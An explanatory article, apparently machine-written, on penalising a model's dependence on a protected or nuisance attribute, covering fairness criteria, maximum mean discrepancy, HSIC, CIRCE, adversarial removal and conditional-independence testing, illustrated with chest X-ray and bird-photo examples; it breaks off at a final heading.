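# Penalising dependence on a protected or nuisance attribute in fairness, disentanglement and causal inference

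## What does it mean to penalise dependence on an attribute?

A dependence penalty is a term in a machine-learning model's training objective that grows as the model's output or intermediate features become more closely associated with a chosen attribute of the data. Training with this term balances accuracy against reducing the association, usually in the hope of removing the association with little loss of accuracy.

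Researchers in several fields penalise dependence on an attribute, for different reasons. In fairness research, the attribute is protected, such as a patient's sex, and the concern is discrimination. In research on reliability, the attribute is a nuisance, such as the background of a photograph, which is correlated with the right answer in the training data but may not be elsewhere. Statisticians who estimate the effect of a treatment from medical records penalise differences between treated and untreated patients so that they can compare the two groups. Disentanglement research tries to make each part of a model's internal features represent one factor of variation, and uses penalties to keep one factor out of the part meant for another.

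The same notation works for all of them. X is the input, Y is the label the model should predict, and V is the attribute it should not depend on. The model first maps X to a list of numbers, the representation φ(X), and a classifier h then turns this representation into the prediction f(X) = h(φ(X)). In the simplest setting, Y and V are each 0 or 1. The training examples must include V, but the finished model makes predictions from X alone.

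### Sex in chest X-rays, background in bird photographs

Suppose X is a chest X-ray, Y records whether the patient has pneumonia, and V is the patient's sex. Neural networks can easily detect sex in such an image. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) reported a score of 0.96 for sex in a cohort of 1,296 hospital patients. This means that a network shown one woman and one man at random ranked the pair correctly 96% of the time, where guessing would score 0.5. They then deliberately skewed the training data. When most of the patients with heart failure were over 63, a network trained in the standard way to diagnose heart failure scored only 0.66 on patients without that skew. A network that had learned its features on a different, unskewed diagnosis scored 0.84, so the images did contain the medical information, but the standard network had relied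 on signs of age instead.

The other case is artificial. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Y is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and V is the background, water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network of the time reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) still uses the training set, in which 95% of each type of bird appears on its usual background, and tests on images balanced across the four combinations.

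The background of a bird photo is clearly irrelevant to the species. Whether sex is irrelevant in an X-ray is less settled, and two closely related papers describe it differently. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) studied both cases and treated background and sex as shortcuts, meaning easy cues whose link to the label is unstable. In *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) returned to the X-rays and used the same penalty, this time because sex is a protected attribute.

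### Independence, overall and given the label

For the X-ray experiment Makar and D'Amour started from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and left many healthy women out of the training set. As a result 30% of the patients had pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia were women, and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Per 1,000 X-rays that gives:

| | Women (V = 1) | Men (V = 0) | Both |
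|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (Y = 1) | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Healthy (Y = 0) | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Makar and colleagues instead describe the skew within each sex, with 90% of women ill and 90% of men healthy. That would make 250 of the 1,000 patients women, rather than 340, but the lesson is the same.

Two variables A and B are independent, written A ⊥ B, when knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. Formally, P(A = a, B = b) = P(A = a) × P(B = b) for all values a and b. Disease and sex are far from independent in this table. If they were independent, the pneumonia row would contain 0.30 × 0.34 × 1,000 = 102 women, but it contains 270.

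A perfect diagnosis, with f(X) = Y for every patient, would flag 270 of the 340 women (79%) and 30 of the 660 men (4.5%), so the prediction would depend on sex. But it would flag all 300 patients with pneumonia, women and men alike, and none of the 700 healthy patients. Once the true label is known, sex is therefore of no further help in guessing the prediction. This is conditional independence, written f(X) ⊥ V | Y, and it requires that for each value y the predictions have the same distribution among women with Y = y as among men with Y = y.

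A much worse rule ignores the lungs and flags every woman. It classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly, so ordinary training may well produce something like it. The rule depends on sex both overall and given the label, since it flags all the healthy women and none of the healthy men. In a hospital where half of the ill and half of the healthy patients are women, it would be right half the time.

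Unconditional independence does not guarantee a good rule either. Suppose a third rule flags 30% of each sex, which means 102 women and 198 men, with as few errors as those quotas allow. The rule is independent of sex, but it misses 168 women with pneumonia and flags 168 healthy men, because more than 102 women are ill and fewer than 198 men are. Given the label, it depends heavily on sex, since it flags 38% of the ill women and all of the ill men.

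No useful model can satisfy both conditions at once on this table. If f(X) ⊥ V | Y holds, the model flags ill patients at some rate a and healthy patients at some rate b, whatever their sex. It then flags 0.79a + 0.21b of the women and 0.045a + 0.955b of the men. These shares are equal only if a = b, in which case the model flags ill and healthy patients equally often and is useless for diagnosis. Makar and D'Amour use essentially this argument to prove that the best predictor for their setting cannot be independent of V when Y and V are associated. Anyone who wants to penalise dependence on sex therefore has to choose which dependence to penalise, and the counts alone don't determine which.

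### How the data came about

A causal graph records the missing information. It consists of variables and arrows. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, define an arrow from A to B to mean that forcing A to a different value would change how likely the values of B are, with all else held constant. The arrows come from knowledge of how the data arose. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, stress that data cannot supply them, because for any dataset one can draw opposing graphs that fit it equally well.

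Associations travel along paths in the graph, and three patterns determine how. In a chain A → B → C, A and C are associated, and holding B fixed removes the association. The same is true of a common cause, A ← B → C. Jones and colleagues give the example of age, which raises the risk of both deafness and bladder cancer. The two conditions are associated in the population, but not among people of the same age.

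A path through a common effect, A → B ← C, is instead closed unless one conditions on B or on something B causes. In the same example, smoking and age both raise the risk of bladder cancer and are unrelated in the population at large. A researcher who studies only patients with bladder cancer will find the two associated, because if a patient never smoked, something else must explain the cancer, and age is one possible explanation. Two variables are independent, given whatever one has conditioned on, if every path between them is closed.

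Selection into the data is an easily overlooked case of this last pattern. Whether an X-ray entered the pneumonia training set depended on both the patient's diagnosis and sex. Inclusion is therefore a common effect of Y and V, and the dataset contains only the X-rays that were included. This selection alone produced the strong association in the table, which is not evidence that being a woman causes pneumonia. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) draw a dashed line between Y and V for any association that comes from selection or from an unobserved common cause.

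We can apply these rules to the X-ray graph. Makar and D'Amour assume that pneumonia affects the image only through certain features, X\*, which sex does not alter, and that a model could in principle recover those features from the image. Their graph is Y → X\* → X ← V, plus a dashed line between Y and V. The path from X\* to V through the image X is closed because X is a common effect. The path through Y and the dashed line is open, but conditioning on Y closes it. X\* and V are therefore associated overall but independent given Y (X\* ⊥ V | Y). Any model that uses only X\* inherits this conditional independence, which is the pattern the perfect diagnosis showed. Without the dashed line, X\* and V would be independent even without conditioning on Y.

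Makar and D'Amour think the assumption about X\* is reasonable for pneumonia, which looks much the same in women and men. They give electrocardiograms as a case where the assumption fails because age changes how the disease appears. The trace of a heart condition in a child is very different from the trace in an adult.

The direction of the arrow between label and input also matters. In the X-ray graph, the disease shapes the image, so the model predicts a cause from its effect. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) named this anti-causal prediction and gave the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. In causal prediction, the input produces the label, as when a model predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. Castro and colleagues offer a practical test, which is whether editing the image beforehand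 could have changed the label. If so, the image causes the label. By this test, one set of skin photographs can support both kinds of task. Predicting a biopsy result is anti-causal because editing the photograph would not change the result. But if a doctor inspects the photograph and judges it "suspicious", predicting that verdict is causal because it depends on the picture.

The graph for the pneumonia case simplifies the relationship between image and label. CheXpert's labels came from software that processed radiologists' reports, and a report is partly a reading of the image. Jones and colleagues discuss this labelling practice as a source of bias in its own right. Castro and colleagues add that a report may also draw on blood tests and other results, which makes the causal direction hard to determine. Treating the task as anti-causal is defensible if the label tracks the disease closely,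 but it remains an assumption.

### The shared objective and its four choices

Veitch and colleagues and Makar and colleagues both train models by minimising a sum of the same form:

average of ℓ(f(X), Y) + α × D

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, which is large when the prediction is far from the label. D is a measure of statistical dependence that equals zero when the desired independence holds, and α sets how heavily dependence is penalised. Both papers base D on maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions, though Veitch and colleagues note that any technique for enforcing the independence would work in principle.

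When α is zero, this is ordinary training. When α is very high, the model can avoid the penalty by ignoring its input, because a constant output is independent of everything. Veitch and colleagues saw this in a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where the most heavily penalised models gave the same answer to every input.

The table shows how much the choice of D matters. Let the loss be the share of wrong diagnoses, and D the squared gap between the shares of women and men that the model flags. The perfect diagnosis has a loss of 0 and a gap of 0.75, so it scores 0.56α. A model that labels everyone healthy has a loss of 0.30 and no gap, so it scores 0.30. Once α exceeds about 0.54, this useless model has a lower, and therefore better, score than the perfect one. If D is instead the sum of the squared gaps among the ill and among the healthy, the perfect diagnosis scores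 0 at every α, and no model can score lower.

The choice of D therefore implicitly includes whether to condition, and on what. In these two papers, the options are to condition on nothing or on Y, but one could also condition on other variables.

Penalties also differ in what they apply to. Veitch and colleagues penalise dependence in the prediction f(X), while Makar and colleagues penalise it in the representation φ(X). Penalising the representation is stricter, because if φ(X) is independent of V, then so is anything computed from it, including f(X). The reverse doesn't hold, since a representation can contain plenty of information about sex that the final classifier doesn't use. A penalty can also apply to a single block of the representation and leave the rest free to encode V, which matters mostly for disentanglement.

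The penalty can be applied to any recorded attribute V, whether or not removing it makes sense. Jones and colleagues consider a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, with age as the attribute. Age is often listed as a sensitive attribute, but it is also a real risk factor and will still be one when the model is in use. Forcing the model to ignore age would make its predictions worse for no gain. In treatment-effect estimation, V is the treatment rather than a nuisance attribute, and the penalty is meant to allow a fair comparison between treated and untreated patients.

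The last choice is the population in which to measure dependence. This can be the observed population or one reweighted so that rare combinations of Y and V count for more and the two are no longer associated. Reweighting the table this way while keeping its row and column totals gives 102 women and 198 men with pneumonia. A perfect diagnosis then flags 30% of each sex, so even the unconditional penalty is zero. Makar and colleagues weight both the loss and the penalty this way.

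Because the formula leaves four choices open, it can resemble many methods. Makar and colleagues say in their abstract that their analysis highlights properties of training techniques common in the causal inference, fairness and disentanglement literatures. Their paper supports this most directly for fairness, since two of the models in their experiments carry penalties that enforce known fairness criteria. For causal inference, they cite earlier methods of estimating treatment effects but only call the penalties similar. Their review of related work does not discuss any disentanglement methods.

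Whether a method is a special case has to be checked for each method separately, by fixing the four choices, writing out the resulting objective and comparing it with the one that users of the method actually minimise. Even an exact match would not mean that the guarantees also apply. Veitch and colleagues note that some methods for adapting a model to new sources of data penalise dependence on the source given the label. For anti-causal data, this can be the same condition that they derive for a nuisance attribute, with the source in place of V. They call the agreement "essentially a coincidence", because the website a review came from and the sentiment of the review play different causal roles, and a prediction that should ignore one need not ignore the other.

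## How is dependence measured and reduced during training?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights in many small steps. Each step uses a minibatch of perhaps a few dozen training examples. A dependence measure D therefore has to change smoothly with the weights and be possible to estimate from one minibatch. Several measures meet both requirements, but they differ in what we can conclude from a value of zero.

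### Covariance

The simplest measure of dependence is the covariance between the prediction f(X) and the attribute V, which is the average of f(X) × V minus the product of the averages of f(X) and V. When V is 0 or 1, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap between the two groups' average predictions, where p is the share of examples with V = 1, so zero covariance means the groups have the same average. This implies independence for a yes-or-no prediction, because the average determines the whole distribution, but a risk score or a representation can have the same average in both groups and still depend on V.

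Suppose one number in φ(X) is −1 or +1 for women and −2 or +2 for men, with both signs equally likely. The number averages zero in both groups, so its covariance with sex is zero and a covariance penalty has nothing to reduce. Yet its absolute value is 1 for every woman and 2 for every man, so a classifier h with one hidden layer could easily determine each patient's sex. Zero covariance does guarantee that logistic regression, a linear classifier, gains nothing from the number when predicting sex. Linear concept erasure, a technique used on language models, aims for this weaker guarantee.

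### Maximum mean discrepancy

Comparing the groups on the square of the number would have revealed the difference, because the average square is 1 for women and 4 for men. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends this idea to a whole class of functions. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the largest gap between the two groups' averages for any function in the class. If the class contained all bounded continuous functions, an MMD of zero would prove that the two distributions are identical, but the maximum over so many functions could not be estimated from a finite sample.

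They therefore restrict the class to functions built from a kernel k(a, b), a formula that scores how similar two points are, and cap the functions' size and roughness. The maximum then has an exact solution:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are independent draws from one group, and b and b′ are independent draws from the other. The result is zero when members of different groups are as similar, on average, as members of the same group. The usual kernel is the Gaussian, exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²), whose bandwidth σ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. For the example above:

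| Kernel | Two women | Two men | A woman and a man | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, a × b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.568 | 0.500 | 0.309 | 0.450 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2.5 | 0.863 | 0.639 | 0.705 | 0.092 |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.0006 |

The linear kernel compares only means, so it fails just as the covariance did. A polynomial kernel of degree two also compares variances, but as Gretton and colleagues note, it cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tail weights. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. For a two-valued V, this equality is equivalent to φ(X) ⊥ V.

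This guarantee holds at any bandwidth, but the table shows that it can be of little practical use. At σ = 10 nearly all pairs look alike, and sampling noise would hide a value of 0.0006. If σ is far below the typical distance between examples, each example resembles only itself, and a small sample again reveals little. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes a common rule of thumb, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of examples. With one patient at each of the four values, that gives 2.5. Makar and colleagues instead tune the bandwidth together with the penalty weight α.

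The estimate from a minibatch can be biased or unbiased. The biased version includes each example's similarity to itself and is never negative, while the unbiased version omits those terms and can be negative. For two groups of m and n examples with identical distributions, the biased version with a Gaussian kernel has an expected value of (1/m + 1/n)(1 − κ), where κ is the mean similarity of two independent examples. This bias is negligible with hundreds of examples per group but not with a handful.

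### Attributes with many values

MMD compares two groups at a time. If V records which of 20 hospitals took an X-ray, a penalty on every pair of hospitals needs 190 terms, and if V is a patient's exact age, there are no groups to compare. For attributes with many values, Makar and colleagues suggest the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

HSIC uses one kernel for φ(X) and another for V. Each kernel implicitly defines a long list of functions, and HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every function on one list and every function on the other. If both kernels are Gaussian, an HSIC of zero means φ(X) and V are independent. If V is 0 or 1 and its kernel is linear, HSIC equals MMD² times p²(1 − p)². In the X-ray data, where 34% of the patients are women, that factor is about 0.05, so the same α would penalise dependence about 20 times less under HSIC than under MMD².

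In *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025) generate synthetic tables of personal data and use centred kernel alignment, an extension of HSIC, to make the generator's internal representation independent of a protected attribute.

### Adversaries and mutual information

Another approach trains a second network, the adversary, to predict V from φ(X), while the first network learns a representation from which the adversary predicts V poorly. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe the usual implementation, gradient reversal. A layer between the representation and the adversary leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number in the backward pass. The same training step therefore improves the adversary's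 prediction of V and changes φ to make that prediction worse.

The mutual information between φ(X) and V is the average reduction in uncertainty about V from knowing φ(X), and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Computing it directly requires the full distribution of φ(X), which is infeasible for a representation with hundreds of numbers, so methods rely on bounds. An adversary that predicts V from φ(X) gives a lower bound, which is the uncertainty about V minus the adversary's average loss (its cross-entropy, in bits). The bound equals the mutual information only if the adversary is the best possible predictor.

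Gradient reversal thus reduces a lower bound on the mutual information, which can still be high when the bound is zero. If the adversary in the earlier example is a logistic regression, and there are equal numbers of women and men, its best fit gives every patient a 50% chance of being a woman, so the bound is 0 bits. The true mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum possible, because the number determines sex exactly.

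An upper bound of zero on the information that the representation φ(X) contains about V would prove that the two are independent. Because φ(X) cannot contain more information about V than about the input X, limiting its information about X also limits its information about V. However, lowering that limit to zero would also remove all information about Y.

### Conditioning on the label

The methods so far target φ(X) ⊥ V. When the target is φ(X) ⊥ V | Y and Y is binary, the obvious method is to split each minibatch by label, compute the MMD separately among the ill and among the healthy, and add the two values.

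Slicing a minibatch by diagnosis can leave too few patients of one sex to compare reliably. A minibatch of 64 patients from the skewed X-ray data contains on average 17 women and 2 men with pneumonia, 40 healthy men and 4 or 5 healthy women. About one batch in seven contains no man with pneumonia, so the sexes can't be compared among the ill. With 17 women and 2 men, the biased estimate of MMD² averages 0.56(1 − κ), or 0.28 if κ is one half, even when the representation is independent of sex given the diagnosis. Training can lower this figure by making all the ill patients' representations alike, without reducing any dependence on sex. Makar and colleagues suspected that such instability explained why their sliced penalty did worse on X-rays than one computed on reweighted data.

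An adversary can take Y as an extra input, so it needs no explicit slicing. *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation* (Hwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses two discriminators, networks that distinguish real data from substitutes. The substitute for an example's representation comes from another example in the batch with the same label. One discriminator receives the representation and the label, and the other also receives V. If V helps to distinguish real from substitute, the representation depends on V given Y, so the penalty is the squared difference between the two discriminators' losses.

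The method was tested on artificial images in which two pairs of blobs both gave clues to the label, with the second pair as V. An ordinary network reached 94% balanced accuracy, and its features had a squared distance correlation of 0.432 with V, where zero means independence. Penalising the prediction lowered the correlation to 0.298, and penalising the representation lowered it to 0.055. With the representation penalty, accuracy was 84%, close to the calculated maximum of 83% for a classifier using only the first pair. The method draws its substitutes from examples with the same label in the batch, so it is still weak on rare combinations, and its discriminators can miss some dependence, as any adversary can.

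### Regressing out the label first

Slicing fails when Y is a continuous variable such as blood pressure or camera angle, because each value may occur only once. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) avoids slicing by removing from V the part that Y predicts. Pogodin and colleagues call the resulting measure CIRCE, for conditional independence regression covariance.

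The X-ray table can show the idea in miniature. Women make up 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. Subtracting these predicted shares from V leaves a residual of 0.1 for an ill woman, −0.9 for an ill man, 0.9 for a healthy woman and −0.1 for a healthy man. The three diagnostic rules from the previous section then score as follows:

| Rule | Covariance with V | Covariance with the residual |
|---|---|---|
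| Perfect diagnosis | 0.168 | 0 |
| Flag every woman | 0.224 | 0.090 |
| Flag 30% of each sex | 0 | −0.034 |

Using the residual turns the conditional problem into a marginal one, so no slicing is needed. An ordinary covariance with the residual is zero for the perfect diagnosis and non-zero for the other two rules.

A single covariance can miss dependence on V that is non-linear, or effects that cancel, as when a model favours women among the ill and men among the healthy. CIRCE therefore applies the idea to kernel features. Before training, a regression on held-out data predicts the kernel features of V from Y, and subtracting the predictions gives residual features. During training, the penalty multiplies the similarity of two examples' representations, the similarity of their labels and the alignment of their residual features, then averages this product over all pairs in the minibatch.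 Pairs with very different labels contribute almost nothing, so CIRCE works like a soft form of slicing.

Pogodin and colleagues prove that, with rich enough kernels and an exact regression, CIRCE is zero if and only if φ(X) ⊥ V | Y. The proof uses a 1980 result by Daudin, which shows that only one side of the covariance needs adjusting for Y. CIRCE adjusts V, which does not change as the network learns, so a single regression before training is enough. A rival measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion, needs three regressions, two of them repeated on every minibatch. CIRCE's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its single regression, and the error can shrink slowly. In the favourable case they analyse, halving the error takes 16 times as many held-out examples.

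One experiment shows why the kernel features matter. The network had to predict the vertical position of a shape from a picture in which that position was noisy. The horizontal position offered an easy shortcut because it equalled the true label plus a small multiple of V squared. V was symmetric around zero and therefore uncorrelated with the horizontal position, much as sex was uncorrelated with the number in the earlier example. A penalty on the plain residual of V, based on the generalised covariance measure, did poorly once the shortcut stopped working. CIRCE did best, followed by the rival criterion.

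### Why conditional independence is hard to confirm

After training, it is simple in principle to test whether φ(X) ⊥ V holds. Shuffling V among the examples destroys any dependence, so comparing the HSIC on the original data with its values after many shuffles gives a test with a known false-alarm rate. If Y takes only a few values, shuffling V among examples with the same Y gives a similar test of conditional independence given Y.

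No such test exists when Y is continuous. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution where conditional independence holds, it also detects dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever form the dependence takes and however large the sample. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the underlying problem in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*. In their example, two quantities each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Y plus separate noise. They are independent given Y, but seem strongly dependent to anyone who doesn't know to look at that digit.

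Few real datasets hide information in the thirtieth decimal place, so He and colleagues asked why these tests also fail on ordinary data. They studied a widely used kernel test that regresses both variables on Y and looks for dependence between the residuals. If the true conditional averages were known, the test would be valid and could detect any dependence given enough data, so the problem is estimating those averages. When both regressions err at the same values of Y, the residuals move together, which the test can mistake for dependence. In one pair of simulations, the false-alarm rate was 21% when the same components of Y drove both the averages and the dependence, and 10% when different components did. Adding test data without improving the regressions raises the false-alarm rate, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect their errors. Fitting the regressions on separate data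 does not fix this.

*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a test that keeps false alarms under control for a limited run of data, though this control still depends on the regressions being accurate enough.

A training penalty can still reduce dependence, because it does not need a known false-alarm rate. He et al. describe CIRCE as useful for training but generally a much worse test. For a continuous label, however, confirming φ(X) ⊥ V | Y from data requires an assumption about how smoothly φ(X) and V vary with Y. The theorem does not apply to the two-valued diagnoses in the X-ray data, where the only obstacle is the number of patients in the rarest group.

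### When the penalty fits only the training data

A low penalty during training is weak evidence even for unconditional independence. Unlike weight decay, which depends only on the network's weights, MMD also depends on the training examples. A flexible network can make the two groups match on those examples even though they still differ among new patients. Makar and colleagues point out that the training MMD then underestimates the population MMD.

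Their safeguard is two-step cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the validation set. For every combination of α and bandwidth, they compute the MMD on each validation set and use a t-test to check whether these values differ from zero. They discard every combination with a p-value below 0.05 and choose the most accurate of the rest. Standard cross-validation selects on accuracy alone, which can favour a model that uses the shortcut when the validation data has the same skew as the training data. In their bird experiments, reweighting the data brought the largest gain, and two-step selection improved results further, mainly in robustness to new combinations of bird and background.

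The t-test is a rough filter. It has little power with only a handful of validation sets, so a model can pass because its MMD values are noisy. A model could also pass because the kernel bandwidth is too wide to detect the difference, as at σ = 10 in the earlier table. If validation uses the same biased estimator as training, a perfectly independent representation could fail the test, because the estimator's average is above zero even then.

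### What remains after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg ran a more direct check on adversarial penalties. They trained networks on Twitter messages for two tasks, predicting a message's sentiment and predicting whether it mentioned another user. They used emojis to label the sentiment and removed them from the text. The protected attributes were the writer's race, as inferred from location and wording, and the writer's gender and age. The data were balanced, so a random guess at any attribute would be right 50% of the time. After training, they froze the representation and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from it.

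During training the adversaries had fallen to about 50%, which looked like complete success. The attackers did better:

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For sentiment and race, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, while an attacker with the same architecture and data reached 56.0% on the same representation. On messages not used in adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. Overfitting does not explain the gap, because attackers also beat chance on the training messages. A more likely reason is that the adversary trains on a representation that changes at every step, whereas the attacker trains on a fixed one.

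Strengthening the adversary only partly helped. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped for only some attributes.

Studies from 2026 report similar results with newer models. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), adversarial training on a language model that summarises health records reduced a simple classifier's accuracy in recovering the patient's recorded gender only from 76.9% to 70.0%. *FairSplit* (2026) separates a representation into a fair part and a sensitive part. On features from the image model CLIP, a linear classifier recovered the sensitive attribute from the fair part with 50–64% accuracy, but a small neural network still recovered it in every setting. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues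 (2026) conclude that most well-known methods do not fully remove demographic information.

The method that did work in their experiments uses invertible networks, and its results show that a leakage score has to measure the same kind of independence that is being sought. On Adult, a standard census dataset for predicting income, removing overall dependence lowered the attackers' score from 0.93 to 0.58, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Among people with the same income label, the score was still 0.85. Targeting dependence given the label lowered that score to 0.55.

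Some leakage comes from the label and is harmless. In the skewed X-ray data, a representation that contained only the correct diagnosis would let an attacker guess the patient's sex correctly 90% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data, so the leakage their attackers found did not come from the label. Leakage also does not prove that the classifier uses the attribute. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed data with one trained on balanced data. The attribute was about equally easy to recover from both kinds of network, although the one trained on balanced data was far more accurate on its worst group.

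## Which fairness criteria are dependence penalties, and which are not?

Three widely used definitions of a fair classifier are statements of independence between the prediction f(X), the label Y and the protected attribute V. The X-ray example illustrated demographic parity, f(X) ⊥ V, and equalised odds, f(X) ⊥ V | Y. The third, sufficiency, is Y ⊥ V | f(X), which requires that among people who receive the same prediction, the label has the same distribution in every group. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) compares the three under the names independence, separation and sufficiency.

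Demographic parity and equalised odds translate directly into penalties, but sufficiency does not.

### The criteria on the X-ray table

The skewed X-ray data contain 270 ill and 70 healthy women, and 30 ill and 630 healthy men. Compare the perfect diagnosis with an imperfect classifier that flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients, whatever their sex:

| | Criterion | Perfect, women | Perfect, men | Imperfect, women | Imperfect, men |
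|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | Demographic parity | 79% | 4.5% | 74% | 14% |
| Ill patients flagged | Equalised odds | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Healthy patients flagged | Equalised odds | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged patients who are ill | Sufficiency | 100% | 100% | 97% | 30% |
| Unflagged patients who are ill | Sufficiency | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0.5% |

The perfect diagnosis violates only demographic parity. The imperfect classifier satisfies only equalised odds. Because it fails sufficiency, a doctor who knows the patient's sex has good reason to interpret the same result differently for men and women. A man it flags is as likely to be ill as a woman it clears (27 out of 90 in both cases).

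Sufficiency is close to calibration within groups, which also requires the scores to be accurate as probabilities. For example, calibration requires that 30% of women with a score of 0.3 are ill, and that 30% of men with that score are too.

However, sufficiency does not stop a model from relying on V. The rule that flags every woman satisfies it, because the prediction already reveals the patient's sex, so knowing the sex adds no information about the outcome. A model that gives every woman a risk of 79% and every man a risk of 4.5% is also perfectly calibrated within groups, although it uses no information about the lungs.

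In the shared objective, D measures how much the model's output or representation depends on V, either unconditionally or given variables that the data fix in advance. Sufficiency falls outside this objective because it concerns how Y depends on V given the model's own output, which changes at every training step. One can penalise violations of sufficiency, but lowering that penalty need not make the prediction less dependent on V.

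### Why the criteria conflict

A model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds on the X-ray table only if it is useless, as shown earlier. The conflict between equalised odds and sufficiency became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups.

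Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings are compatible, and that the first follows from the second when the groups reoffend at different rates. The argument rests on an identity that holds within any group:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the group's base rate (the share of its members with Y = 1), and PPV is the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who have Y = 1). If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

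The X-ray data are far more extreme. Suppose that, for both women and men, a rule flags 90% of ill patients and 90% of the patients it flags are ill. It must then flag 27 of the 70 healthy women (39%) but only 3 of the 630 healthy men (0.5%). The rate for healthy women is 81 times the rate for healthy men, which is also the ratio of women's odds of being ill to men's.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their three conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average for healthy people in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

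We can check this on the X-ray table. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of ill people in that group. Let x be the average score of healthy patients and y the average score of ill patients, with both averages the same for women and men. For women, 70x + 270y = 270, so x = 3.86(1 − y). For men, 630x + 30y = 30, so x = 0.048(1 − y). The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means the diagnosis is perfect. With equal base rates, the two equations would be identical, and imperfect scores could satisfy both. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

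### Choosing a criterion

We can't tell from these theorems which criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds as an alternative to demographic parity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro considered seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups. It can still be the right criterion in hiring or admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, as Chouldechova notes.

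Baer and colleagues are most sceptical of equalised odds. In their loan example, race affects an applicant's credit rating, and the credit rating and the interest rate both affect repayment. The interest rate is independent of race, so a prediction based on it alone satisfies demographic parity. But among people who repaid, the interest rate is associated with race, because repayment is a common effect of the interest rate and the credit rating. The same harmless prediction therefore violates equalised odds. Baer and colleagues conclude that the choice of fairness criterion should depend on the case and on the kind of information the model uses.

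All these arguments justify the constraint by a norm about how to treat people. Makar and D'Amour instead penalised violations of f(X) ⊥ V | Y on X-rays because of an assumption about which features of the image pneumonia and sex affect. If that assumption is false, their argument fails. A causal graph can neither establish nor refute a duty to admit women and men in equal proportion. The same penalty can serve either purpose, but the evidence relevant to whether to use it is different in each case.

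### What the main training methods penalise

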